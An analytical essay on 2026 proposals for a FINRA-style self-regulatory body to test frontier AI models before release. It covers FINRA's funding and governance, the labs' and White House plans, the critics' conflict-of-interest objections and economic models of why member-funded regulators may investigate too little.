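# The conflict-of-interest case against a FINRA-style regulator for frontier AI

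## How FINRA works and the 2026 plans to copy it for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organization that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms in the United States. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that regulates securities markets, supervises it. In 2026 several people and companies proposed a similar body for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. This AI standards body would test the labs' models before release. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, publicly argued for one in July, and news reports the same week linked US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to another. Critics replied that a regulator tends to go easy on the firms that pay it, citing FINRA as an example.

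FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that makes and enforces binding rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. A company that dislikes a trade association's code of conduct can leave the association, but an SRO's rules have the force of law for its members. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists compulsory membership as one of the model's key features, along with industry funding and a supervising agency that can direct the SRO or veto its actions.

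### Membership, money and the board

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires firms that trade securities for the public to join a registered securities association. FINRA is in practice the only one, so brokerages have to join it. It took its present form in a 2007 merger, and FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) counts about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered individuals. A firm that FINRA expels, or a broker it bars, in effect has to leave the business.

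Most of the money comes from the members. FINRA's main income and costs for 2025 were as follows.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Regulatory fees from member firms, after rebates | 990.9 |
| Fees for particular services, such as registrations and qualification exams | 386.5 |
| Contract work, chiefly for exchanges and the market-wide audit trail | 285.6 |
| Fines and other | 77.6 |
| Interest and dividends | 83.0 |
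| Expenses | 1,715.6 |

FINRA collects more in regulatory fees when its members do more business, because one fee is a charge on trading and another depends on each firm's gross income. In 2025, trading and brokers' revenues both exceeded expectations, and the board approved two rebates to member firms totaling $150 million. FINRA's fees as a share of its members' revenues were the lowest in 15 years.

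Fines matter much less to the budget. The $77.6 million was about 4.5% of net revenues, and FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* gives a slightly lower figure of $74.2 million for fines imposed that year. FINRA keeps this money out of its operating budget, ignores it when setting pay, and spends it only on listed purposes such as training, investor education and capital projects, with the approval of the board or its finance committee. In its budget summary for the following year, FINRA (2026) stated that it "can meet its budget goals without imposing any fines". The 2025 accounts support this, since operating income would still be about $30 million without the fines. FINRA therefore depends on the industry through fees and has little financial reason to fine firms heavily.

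FINRA also has a reserve portfolio built from the sale of its stake in the Nasdaq stock exchange, which was completed in 2006. The portfolio stood at $2.3 billion at the end of 2025, enough to cover about sixteen months of expenses. A new regulator would start without such a reserve.

The board of governors has 22 to 25 members. The chief executive holds one seat, and industry governors, who come from the brokerage industry, hold ten. The rest go to public governors, who must have no material business ties to the industry; Thomas counted twelve in July 2026. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, voting in classes by size. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), three of these seats go to small firms (up to 150 registered staff), one to mid-size firms and three to large firms (500 or more). In April 2026 there were 2,847 small firms and 156 large ones, so a large firm's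 vote carries far more weight than a small firm's. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from candidates its nominating committee recommends. Terms last three years, and a governor may generally serve two in a row.

Public governors thus outnumber industry governors, but the industry has a say in choosing them, because its governors vote on the appointments. Nor does the chair have to come from the public side. Scott Curtis, who had chaired the board since 2025 when he stood for re-election in 2026, was also chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a large brokerage group. (In November 2026 FINRA asked to change the make-up of its board.)

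### From a rule to a penalty

FINRA's staff draft a rule, usually after asking member firms and their committees for advice, and the board votes on it. In March 2026, the board approved five proposals (FINRA, 2026). One would shorten the wait before a candidate can retake a qualification exam, and another would drop the requirement that a senior person at the firm approve certain late allocations of orders. FINRA files each approved proposal with the SEC, which publishes it in the Federal Register for comment. The SEC generally has up to 240 days from publication to approve or disapprove the proposal, according to FINRA's policy agenda.

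The SEC does not automatically approve FINRA's rule changes. In 2026 it opened formal proceedings on whether to disapprove changes to two rules, one on the terms of underwriting deals and the other on private placements (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Order Instituting Proceedings*). Fee changes take effect faster. One that FINRA filed on April 28 took effect as soon as the SEC received it (SEC, 2026). The public comments afterwards, and the SEC can suspend such a change within 60 days.

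A disciplinary case usually begins with an examination. In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 risk-based examinations of member firms and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations with a specific cause. It also reviewed about 15,000 investor complaints. Examiners who find a violation can refer it to the enforcement staff or have the firm correct it. Most enforcement cases end in a settlement, in which the firm accepts a penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

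If there is no settlement, the enforcement staff file a complaint and a hearing panel decides it. The panel is normally made up of a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people with industry backgrounds. Either side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a committee of industry and non-industry members that also maintains FINRA's penalty guidelines. After that the firm or broker can appeal to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. In 2025 FINRA barred 187 individuals, suspended 235 and expelled one firm.

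Appeals to the SEC protect the accused more than the public. By law, the SEC can cancel or reduce a FINRA penalty or send the case back, but it cannot raise the penalty. An investor who thinks FINRA dropped a case too early cannot appeal.

The SEC has other tools against leniency. It can bring its own case against the brokerage, and it examines FINRA and oversees its budget, governance and pay. It can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any SRO it supervises, although Thomas notes that it rarely edits them. In an extreme case it can censure FINRA, remove its governors or revoke its registration. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, audits the SEC's oversight. The SEC can therefore formally overrule FINRA on almost anything, but in practice much depends on what it notices, and it is harder to notice a case that FINRA never opened than a rule that FINRA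 has to file.

### Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

This debate often confuses conflicts of interest with regulatory capture. Someone has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to others and a reason of their own to neglect it, whether or not they do. Regulatory capture is an outcome in which the regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public.

Suppose FINRA's board votes to expel a brokerage that pays it several million dollars a year in fees. The governors had a conflict of interest, because the fees gave them a reason to vote the other way, but they were not captured. Capture can also happen without industry fees. Officials at a tax-funded agency may end up serving an industry because they hope for jobs in it or hear from hardly anyone else.

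FINRA's fee schedule and list of governors are enough to establish the conflict of interest. The 2025 rebates illustrate it, since a board with ten industry governors decided how much of the surplus to return to the industry and how much to spend on supervision. But the rebates are not evidence of capture, because FINRA's stated policy is to break even over time, and a regulator with no industry governors might have returned the money too. To show capture, a critic has to compare how FINRA handled its cases with how a regulator without the conflict would have handled them.

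### The plans for AI, April to July 2026

Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had worked at the White House budget office, proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April 2026, and the detailed design followed in July. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance. Google's white paper adopted the FINRA structure under the name "FARO". Google also wanted the rules to cover foreign models and, in the long run, wanted each country to test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals. OpenAI pointed to the expertise of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models.

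In June the government also imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the moves excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

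Thomas had made the proposal two months before the interventions, but they gave the labs a reason to want it. A lab that has just withdrawn a product after an improvised order has something to gain from a regulator with written rules, particularly one that the industry helps to run.

Hassabis published a personal essay on July 14 (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). It was titled "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog*). Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, gives the fullest summary of the plan in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). The leading labs would fund the standards body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of the open-source AI community. Kahn presumes that the labs would also have seats. The body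 would use benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier" and would test those models for safety and security, working with government agencies and laboratories where national security was at stake.

At first, labs would voluntarily submit each model at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model a company wanted to distribute in the United States. Until then, the body would lack the compulsory membership that gives FINRA its authority, and a lab that disliked its findings could stop submitting models. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful.

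The government has never published the Bessent plan, so it is much harder to describe precisely. Bloomberg first reported it on Friday, July 17, a date inferred from PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026). All the specifics in the report come from anonymous sources. They said that Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, much as FINRA does, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. They also said that Wall Street and Silicon Valley would both get a larger role in setting safety standards, which would put some of the labs' customers alongside the labs. One of them said President Trump had not yet looked at the proposal. A White House official would say only that the administration was considering several proposals. Bloomberg could not establish how the regulator would be funded,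 what tests it would run or exactly what the SEC would do.

A securities regulator is an odd place to put AI model testing. Kahn's possible legal reason, that no federal agency except the SEC has an explicit legal mandate to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them, is wrong. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises the National Futures Association, which regulates futures firms. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, added in 2005, puts the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission over the private body that writes reliability standards for the electricity grid. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 gives the Federal Trade Commission a similar role over a private racing authority. Congress strengthened that role in 2022, after a federal appeals court held that the commission's control over the authority's rules was too weak to be constitutional.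 Thomas cites all three industries as precedents.

The SEC has more experience with SROs than any other agency. Thomas acknowledges this but doubts that the agency could evaluate a model for cyber or biological threats. The SEC's current powers concern securities. Whichever agency supervised an AI standards body, Congress would have to pass a law before the body could bind labs that had not agreed to join.

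### Since July: a stalled order and a voluntary accord

No such law has followed. The administration drafted an executive order calling for an SRO for companies with state-of-the-art models, and officials circulated the draft internally, according to two unnamed people who had viewed a draft and described it to the news site The Information. The order had stalled by August, according to the site's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

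It is even unclear which agency would supervise the regulator in the government's version. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis wrote in September that the Treasury wanted a FINRA for AI that would report to a Treasury official. He gave no source, and his account contradicts Bloomberg's. The plan may have changed over the summer, or one of the accounts may be wrong. The same week that Gadinis's article appeared, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

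Meanwhile, OpenAI said publicly on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes as modeled on FINRA. Two weeks later, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report by The Information that gave the project's name. Stan observed that the labs had at first wanted federal oversight but were now reportedly planning an authority of their own. The difference is large because FINRA without the SEC would be an association of brokers with a rulebook, and nobody outside the industry could veto its rules or hear an appeal.

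On September 29 the White House and six companies settled on a looser, voluntary arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan that centers on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). He also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to the AI-generated summary attached to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

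Thomas had wanted to build the supervising agency around CAISI, which is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story that again relies on unnamed sources, said that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the account is right, a supervising agency built on CAISI would start with its independence from the White House, rather than from the labs, in question.

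The accord gained deadlines on December 3, when officials from Trump's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of December, a commitment also reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to the White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) adds that the companies set a January date for board reviews.

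As of early December 2026, the United States has no FINRA for AI, only a voluntary accord under which each lab hires an outside auditor. The accord was meant to improve on FINRA's model, but its payment arrangement is weaker because a lab can usually replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. A brokerage must pay FINRA regardless of its findings and cannot take its fees to a more lenient regulator.

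## The objection raised in July 2026 and the people who made it

Jeremy Kahn set out the main objection to the plan in his Fortune column of July 21, 2026, a week after Hassabis published his essay. Kahn wrote that self-regulatory bodies can suffer from "at least the appearance" of conflicts of interest, and that FINRA definitely has. To show that people accuse FINRA of leniency, he cited Senator Elizabeth Warren, unnamed whistleblowers, the former FINRA enforcement chief Brad Bennett, and an analysis of high-risk brokerages by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms. He concluded only that a self-regulatory body for AI might possibly turn out too lenient as well.

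In the column, Kahn still thought the proposal sounded reasonable and called it politically astute. The Trump administration has repeatedly ruled out a licensing regime, and this body would start as a voluntary scheme at some distance from the government. The labs would pay for it instead of the taxpayer, which Kahn expected the White House to like. Industry funding is thus both the source of the objection and one of the plan's selling points. Kahn doubted that FINRA was the best model, but thought it might be "the closest thing we are going to get" from this administration. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) gives some support for that view, reporting that officials publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" but privately admitted that they could not leave the industry entirely alone.

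Kahn also had a doubt about which models the tests would cover. If the tests became compulsory for models distributed in the United States, they would cover those from foreign companies that wanted American users, and other countries might come to rely on the results. But they would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military. A tax-funded American regulator would have the same gap.

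### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the objection runs as follows:

1. The firms that FINRA polices pay for it and hold some of the seats on its board.
2. This has made FINRA lenient toward them.
3. The SEC's supervision has not corrected the leniency.
4. An AI standards body would share the features that made FINRA lenient.
5. Leniency about AI models could do far more harm than leniency about brokers.

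Kahn made only part of the argument. He mentioned that the SEC oversees FINRA but did not ask how well, and he did not compare the harm a lenient AI regulator could do with the harm a lenient FINRA does.

FINRA's accounts and election rules are enough to show who pays for it and who sits on its board. Public governors outnumber industry governors, and a brokerage cannot withhold its fees. These facts may make the conflict of interest less harmful, but they do not remove it.

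To show that the conflict of interest made FINRA lenient, a critic has to show both that FINRA is lenient and that the conflict is the reason. Few expulsions could mean a lenient regulator or a well-behaved industry, and a small fine could reflect a weak case. The best test is how another regulator, such as the SEC or a state securities agency, treated similar misconduct. Finding the cause requires a comparison in which the source of the money changes and little else does. Sometimes an event or rule outside the researchers' control creates such a comparison, which is called a natural experiment. Researchers can also run their own experiment and randomly assign who pays an inspector. Whistleblowers and internal documents may reveal why FINRA dropped a particular case, but not how often that happens. If tax-funded regulators were just as lenient about the same conduct, FINRA might still be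 lenient, but its funding would be a poor explanation.

Audits of the SEC's oversight can help show whether supervision works, and so can changes in FINRA's enforcement after the SEC has stepped in. A lack of intervention is harder to interpret, because the SEC may have found little wrong or may have looked at too little. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 because of gaps in the industry's policing of itself. More rules and disciplinary actions became subject to federal approval or review, and the SEC gained more power to change SROs' rules and to enforce the law itself. A critic can say this history shows that supervision had been inadequate for decades, while a supporter can say it shows that Congress noticed the problem and fixed it. Neither reading shows whether the SEC has used its stronger powers well since then.

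Nobody has built an AI standards body, so there is no track record to show whether one would share FINRA's weaknesses. The evidence has to come from published proposals, any future law or charter, and self-regulatory organizations in other industries. Under Hassabis's plan, the leading labs would fund the body, so it would share FINRA's reliance on industry funding. Their share of the board is less certain. In July, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that design choices still being made would decide whether such a regulator was viable. If they are right, critics can for now use this step of the objection to warn about the body's design, but they cannot yet claim to know how it would behave.

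Leniency could do much more harm with AI than with brokers. When FINRA misses a dishonest broker, investors lose money, and they can sometimes recover part of it. An AI standards body that missed a dangerous ability might let through a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The relevant evidence includes tests of what models can do, records of incidents, and estimates of how much harm a stricter examiner would have prevented. Those estimates matter because leniency does harm only when the body passes a model that a stricter examiner would have stopped or changed, and nobody else catches the problem.

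Some risks might be outside the body's reach, however strict it was. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a collection of reactions to the essay, quotes the commentator Eli Tyre asking whether a lab would be exempt if it never released a model and only used it internally to develop even more powerful AI. Hassabis's plan centers on review before release, so such a lab might be exempt.

The argument is weaker than its individual steps may suggest, because several of them must all be true. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that FINRA's funding and board made it lenient. Given that, they think it 80% likely that the SEC failed to correct the problem, and given both, 80% likely that an AI body would share it. The probability that all three are true is then only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That would still be alarming for a body meant to prevent disasters. A critic can also leave FINRA out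 and argue from economic theory or other industries that examiners are lenient toward whoever pays them.

Even proof that the body would be lenient would not show that the United States should do without it. A lenient examiner may be better than none, unless its approval gives people false confidence or stops Congress from creating something stricter. This is why Kahn's last point is important. The objection is strongest if the alternative is a well-funded public agency, and weaker if it is letting the labs test their own models.

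### What the critics wanted

Nader Henein, an analyst at the technology research firm Gartner, told the trade publication CIO that "self-regulation is not viable". Kahn reports him as saying that most technology vendors lack the capacity to regulate themselves and that self-regulation would necessarily lead to conflicts of interest.

The capacity objection is separate from the conflict-of-interest objection, since an honest examiner without enough skilled staff would also pass dangerous models. It applies poorly to the frontier labs, which employ many of the people best able to test their models. Any body that the labs fund would have a conflict of interest, but that alone does not show that it would be lenient.

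Henein's objection also depends on what he meant by self-regulation. In an essay quoted by GARP, an association of risk managers, Hassabis had proposed a "federally overseen public-private partnership or self-regulatory organization" (SRO). Voluntary self-regulation already exists in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that at the time included every major lab except Musk's xAI. As Lawfare points out, the forum lacks an SRO's legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Membership in Hassabis's body would also have been voluntary at first, so Henein's criticism applies more strongly to that early stage than to FINRA.

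Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called the proposal "self-serving" and described an industry determined to race ahead whatever the harm. The labs did have something to gain, but a rule can benefit both the company that proposes it and the public. A careful carmaker may want compulsory crash tests because its rivals would fail them, and drivers would benefit too. Levy's suspicion is a good reason to examine the proposal's details, such as who decides which models count as frontier and what happens when a lab refuses a test, but it does not show that those details are bad.

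Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the scientific director of the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, made a narrower criticism. In remarks Kahn published, he indicated that he could accept a voluntary start for pragmatic reasons, but he wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the body's standards.

Bengio had taken a similar position in earlier testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca. He said that self-regulation can be a good intermediate step because companies can set it up quickly, but that without compulsory rules that are the same for everyone, some will have an incentive to cut corners. Under the 30-day review, for example, a lab that waits for the results may lose a month to a rival that skips the test, and that delay matters most when the labs are in a close race.

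Brokerages cannot opt out of FINRA, so FINRA does not have this problem. Making the AI body more like FINRA would meet Bengio's first demand. His second would add an outside check, but that check would have the same weakness as the September accord if the labs chose and paid the auditors.

Graham Steele, whose background is in financial regulation, has been minority chief counsel of the Senate Banking Committee and worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, according to an older biography in American Banker's *Graham Steele*. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) argued that SROs could be one piece of AI regulation but never all of it. His position leaves room for something like FINRA, provided that public regulation goes well beyond it. The article appeared on September 23, when the labs were already discussing a standards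 body of their own.

Steele also warned against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. This worry is separate from leniency, but a body dominated by the largest labs might both go easy on them and make it hard for newcomers to compete, for example by requiring tests that only a rich company could afford. The Roosevelt Institute, the think tank that published Steele's article, had raised the same concern nine days earlier. Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Fear Itself* that companies can use "safety" as a moat, meaning that alarm about AI can help them justify barriers against competitors.

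Some supporters of the plan share this fear. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* backed an AI regulator on the FINRA model but argued that any compulsory version should expire after five years. The body would have to show that it had improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest labs, and Congress would then vote again. The article also called for due process and meaningful government review, to keep the regulator from becoming a private government. Its concern was that the body might have too much power over companies, whereas Kahn's was that it might use too little.

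The AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, a more radical critic, would not be satisfied even with a strict and independent SRO. "We need to prohibit superintelligence, not give industry regulatory power," he wrote in a reply that *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reproduces. Leahy and Hassabis disagree about whether companies should build such systems at all, so better evidence about FINRA would not resolve their disagreement.

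### Expert opinion and the speakers' interests

Experts can point out a mechanism that others have missed, as Bengio did with the incentive to skip voluntary tests, and people who have worked inside a regulator can report facts that outsiders do not know. But opinions cannot establish how often FINRA has been lenient with a firm or how much its funding contributed. Kahn's column gives no sign that Henein or Levy had studied FINRA's cases, and their remarks in it are only a sentence or two long. Steele knows financial regulation and Bengio knows AI, but nobody has run an SRO for frontier models.

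Counting critics and supporters does not help much, because they are not a representative sample. Reporters look for people with clear views, and executives who respond publicly to a rival's essay have their own reasons for doing so.

The critics have interests too. Gartner sells advice about technology, and an independent analyst benefits from press attention. LawZero works on AI safety and could gain influence or funding if independent checks became mandatory. The Roosevelt Institute already favored public oversight of AI over self-regulation when it published Steele's article. These interests are mostly indirect, whereas several of the people who welcomed the plan run companies that the new body would test.

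| Who | Response to the plan | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Proposed it | His lab would help pay for the body and submit models to it |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, and Elon Musk, xAI | Called it thoughtful | Their labs would be in the same position |
| Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Endorsed it | Microsoft develops AI models and has invested in OpenAI; Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis |
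| Jack Dorsey, Block, and Aaron Levie, Box | Endorsed it | Their companies use AI in their products |
| Ashton Kutcher and Chamath Palihapitiya | Praised it | Both invest in technology companies |
| David Sacks, former White House AI czar | Saw merit in it | He has generally opposed technology regulation |

Most of these names come from Kahn. Peers adds the two investors in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Some of the support was also vague. Musk called the plan a good starting point for discussions, which does not commit xAI to anything.

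Under the plan, the labs would accept burdens such as fees and delays in return for written rules that they could influence. Hassabis discussed the idea with the administration and other labs before publishing it. He told Axios that the administration's response was "very positive" and that the other major lab leaders broadly agreed (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

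The proposal also helped the companies politically, because it came from a widely respected scientist and gave them a common position to present to lawmakers. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) observed that the industry faced rising populist anger and that several of its best-known leaders had damaged reputations. By August, Hassabis had stepped back from the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind and was using the change to push for independent oversight, according to the Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026). That may have weakened his personal conflict of interest, but Google's interest in the plan had not changed.

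These interests do not prove that the supporters are wrong, just as FINRA's fees do not prove that it is lenient. Support usually counts for more when it comes from someone who would be expected to object. Sacks's support is weaker evidence than it might seem, because he was comparing the plan with direct government regulation of frontier AI, which he liked less. He could have preferred an SRO because he expected it to be more competent than a government agency, or easier on the companies.

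## What economic theory predicts about regulators paid by their members

Economists have modeled how a regulator would behave if it put its members' interests first. These models help identify what would make a regulator lenient and what might keep it strict, but they cannot show that FINRA is lenient.

The basic theory concerns a single firm deciding whether to break a rule. If the firm cares only about money, it complies when

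chance of getting caught × penalty ≥ gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a brokerage could make $10 million by selling unsuitable investments, and FINRA catches one in five firms that do this. To cancel the expected gain, the penalty has to be at least $50 million, because a one-in-five chance of losing $50 million costs the firm $10 million on average. That total includes any repayment, so if the firm has to hand back the $10 million, a $40 million fine is enough. A total penalty of $20 million costs the firm only $4 million on average, even though it is twice the gain.

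A regulator can be lenient by reducing either the penalty or the chance of catching the firm. Halving the penalty to $25 million, or halving the chance to one in ten, lowers the expected cost to $5 million and makes breaking the rule profitable. Outsiders can more easily spot the smaller penalty, because they can read about a fine but not about an investigation that never began. A regulator that wanted to help its members quietly would therefore investigate less.

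Becker (2015), a former general counsel of the SEC, thought the agency would probably gain little from heavier sanctions and more from punishing certain violations more reliably and quickly. He based this on 35 years of legal practice and warned that his article was not a systematic study. Penalties alone also cannot deter every violation, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. If FINRA caught only one in 500 of the firms in the example, the penalty would have to be $5 billion, which would bankrupt most brokerages. Thomas (2026) similarly argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that an AI lab that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it has little reason to worry about the full size of the damages in a lawsuit.

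### Why a regulator run by its members would investigate too little

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) studies self-regulatory organizations (SROs) such as the National Association of Securities Dealers, which became part of FINRA in 2007. In its model, a customer hires a broker to make an investment but cannot see whether it turns out well or badly. If it turns out well, the broker can report a bad result and keep the difference, unless the SRO investigates. The SRO decides in advance how often to investigate and how heavily to punish, choosing the policy that is best for its members as a group.

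*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) describes a model in which customers have two ways to keep a broker honest. They can rely on punishment, which works only if the SRO investigates often enough, or they can promise the broker a bonus for reporting a good result. Punishment costs customers less. The less the SRO investigates, the larger the bonus has to be.

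A simplified example shows how the brokers profit. Suppose a good investment returns $200 and a bad one $20, so a broker who reports a good return as a bad one can pocket $180. If the SRO investigates, the lying broker loses that money and the customer's bonus for honesty but pays no fine. Lying therefore earns $180 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the chance of an investigation, and the bonus must be at least that much. The minimum bonus is $60 if the SRO investigates two-thirds of the time, $120 if it investigates one-third of the time, and $180 if it never investigates.

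Competition among brokers does not eliminate this bonus, because a customer who offered less would end up with a broker who lies. *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), which presents an earlier version of the model, describes the SRO's policy as "designed to mute this competition". If brokers are indifferent to risk, controlling enforcement is as profitable for them as acting together as a monopoly.

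The SRO still does some investigating, because some customers would take their money elsewhere if the bonuses became too large. It chooses the investigation rate that maximizes its members' total earnings from the customers who stay. DeMarzo and colleagues also found that the SRO enforces more vigorously when customers have better alternatives. Cheaper investigations do not necessarily help, and might even lead the SRO to investigate less. Better tools would therefore not be enough to make a lenient regulator stricter.

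Customers in this model lose money by paying brokers too much, not through fraud, because the bonuses keep brokers honest. To explain why leniency would lead to more misconduct, a critic has to add an assumption, such as that customers don't know how rarely the SRO investigates and so offer bonuses that are too small.

The SRO in the model is lenient because it puts brokers first, not because of who pays for it. Customers bear the cost of the investigations. A tax-funded body with the same goal would be just as lenient, and an industry-funded body might be strict if it had a different goal. If the model is right, FINRA's industry governors, though a minority on its board, are a greater concern than its fees.

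### How a government threat changes the result

DeMarzo and colleagues then added a government that wants what is best for customers. Its investigations cost more than the SRO's because it has less access to information. It sees how often the SRO investigates and then decides whether to conduct its own investigations.

Van Koten and Ortmann calculated the payoffs for a case in which an investigation costs the government four times as much as it costs the SRO. The government and the SRO could each choose no investigations, a low rate (32%) or a high rate (67%). The table shows the government's best reply to each of the SRO's choices, with payoffs in points.

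| SRO's choice | Government's best reply | Payoff to the SRO's members | Payoff to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | 8 | 6 |
| Low | Low | 10 | 9 |
| High | None | 11 | 13 |

Without a government, the SRO would choose the low rate, which would earn its members 17 points and its customers 7. With a government, the low rate would earn the members only 10, because the government would add its own expensive investigations and some customers would leave. The SRO does slightly better by investigating at the high rate itself, so the government never investigates anyone, and the customers' payoff rises from 7 to 13.

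The SRO does just enough to keep the government out, so the result depends on how often the government would investigate on its own. If it would investigate no more often than the SRO, the threat of it stepping in has no effect. The threat is also weaker when investigations cost the government more. In a variant where good investments are more common, raising the government's cost per investigation from 20 to 55 points lowers the rate it would choose from 94% to 85%. That drop is modest, but an agency that could hardly test AI models would be a much weaker threat, which is a reason to take seriously Thomas's doubt about the SEC's technical ability.

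Thomas relies on the same reasoning in his own design. He argues that without pressure, an SRO's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He wants the supervising agency to be able to request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the SRO's response is inadequate. The agency could also enforce the rules directly against the labs, which would give the SRO a reason to act first.

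Van Koten and Ortmann tested whether people would respond to the threat as the model predicts. In a 2011 experiment in Prague, 168 participants played the SRO or the government for ten rounds and earned money according to their choices. In the last few rounds, 50–60% of pairs reached the predicted outcome, compared with the 11% expected from random choices. By the end, players in the government's role chose their best reply more than 90% of the time. Those in the SRO's role made more mistakes because they had to predict the government's response.

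The researchers concluded that the results matched the predictions. But they paid the SRO players for serving the members and assumed that brokers and customers would behave as in the theory. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a visible threat makes an SRO stricter, but it does not test whether real SROs put their members first.

The model also assumes that customers know how often the SRO investigates and can go elsewhere, and that the government can see the SRO's policy, cares about customers and can always act last. In practice, the SEC may not know which cases FINRA has declined to open, and an agency with a limited budget may be unable to carry out its threat.

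The prediction can also depend on the SRO's goal. Reiffen and Robe (2008), in *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges*, found that an exchange that maximizes its shareholders' income often has more reason to enforce its rules than one that maximizes its members' income. A private regulator, even a profit-seeking one, can therefore be stricter than its members would like.

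An SRO can leave customers worse off than they would be without one. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) considers customers who can also discipline brokers through the brokers' reputations. The threat of an SRO investigation can displace that discipline, which may benefit the brokers at the customers' expense. Something similar could happen in AI if large customers stopped doing their own checks because a standards body had approved a model.

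### Harm to people who are not customers

The economists modeled brokers who cheat their own customers. Applying their reasoning to dangerous AI models is an inference, and the biggest difference is that the people harmed may not be the developer's customers.

Some AI risks do fit the economic model. If a lab's AI agent deletes a bank's records, the bank can switch to another lab. If such failures were common, the whole industry would lose business, so an SRO run by the labs would have a commercial reason to prevent them. But if an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon, the victims may never have used the model, and so would have had no contract to renegotiate or subscription to cancel. An SRO that served only its members' interests would ignore these deaths except where they led to lawsuits, lost sales or new laws. It would probably do less about dangers to outsiders than about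 dangers to customers.

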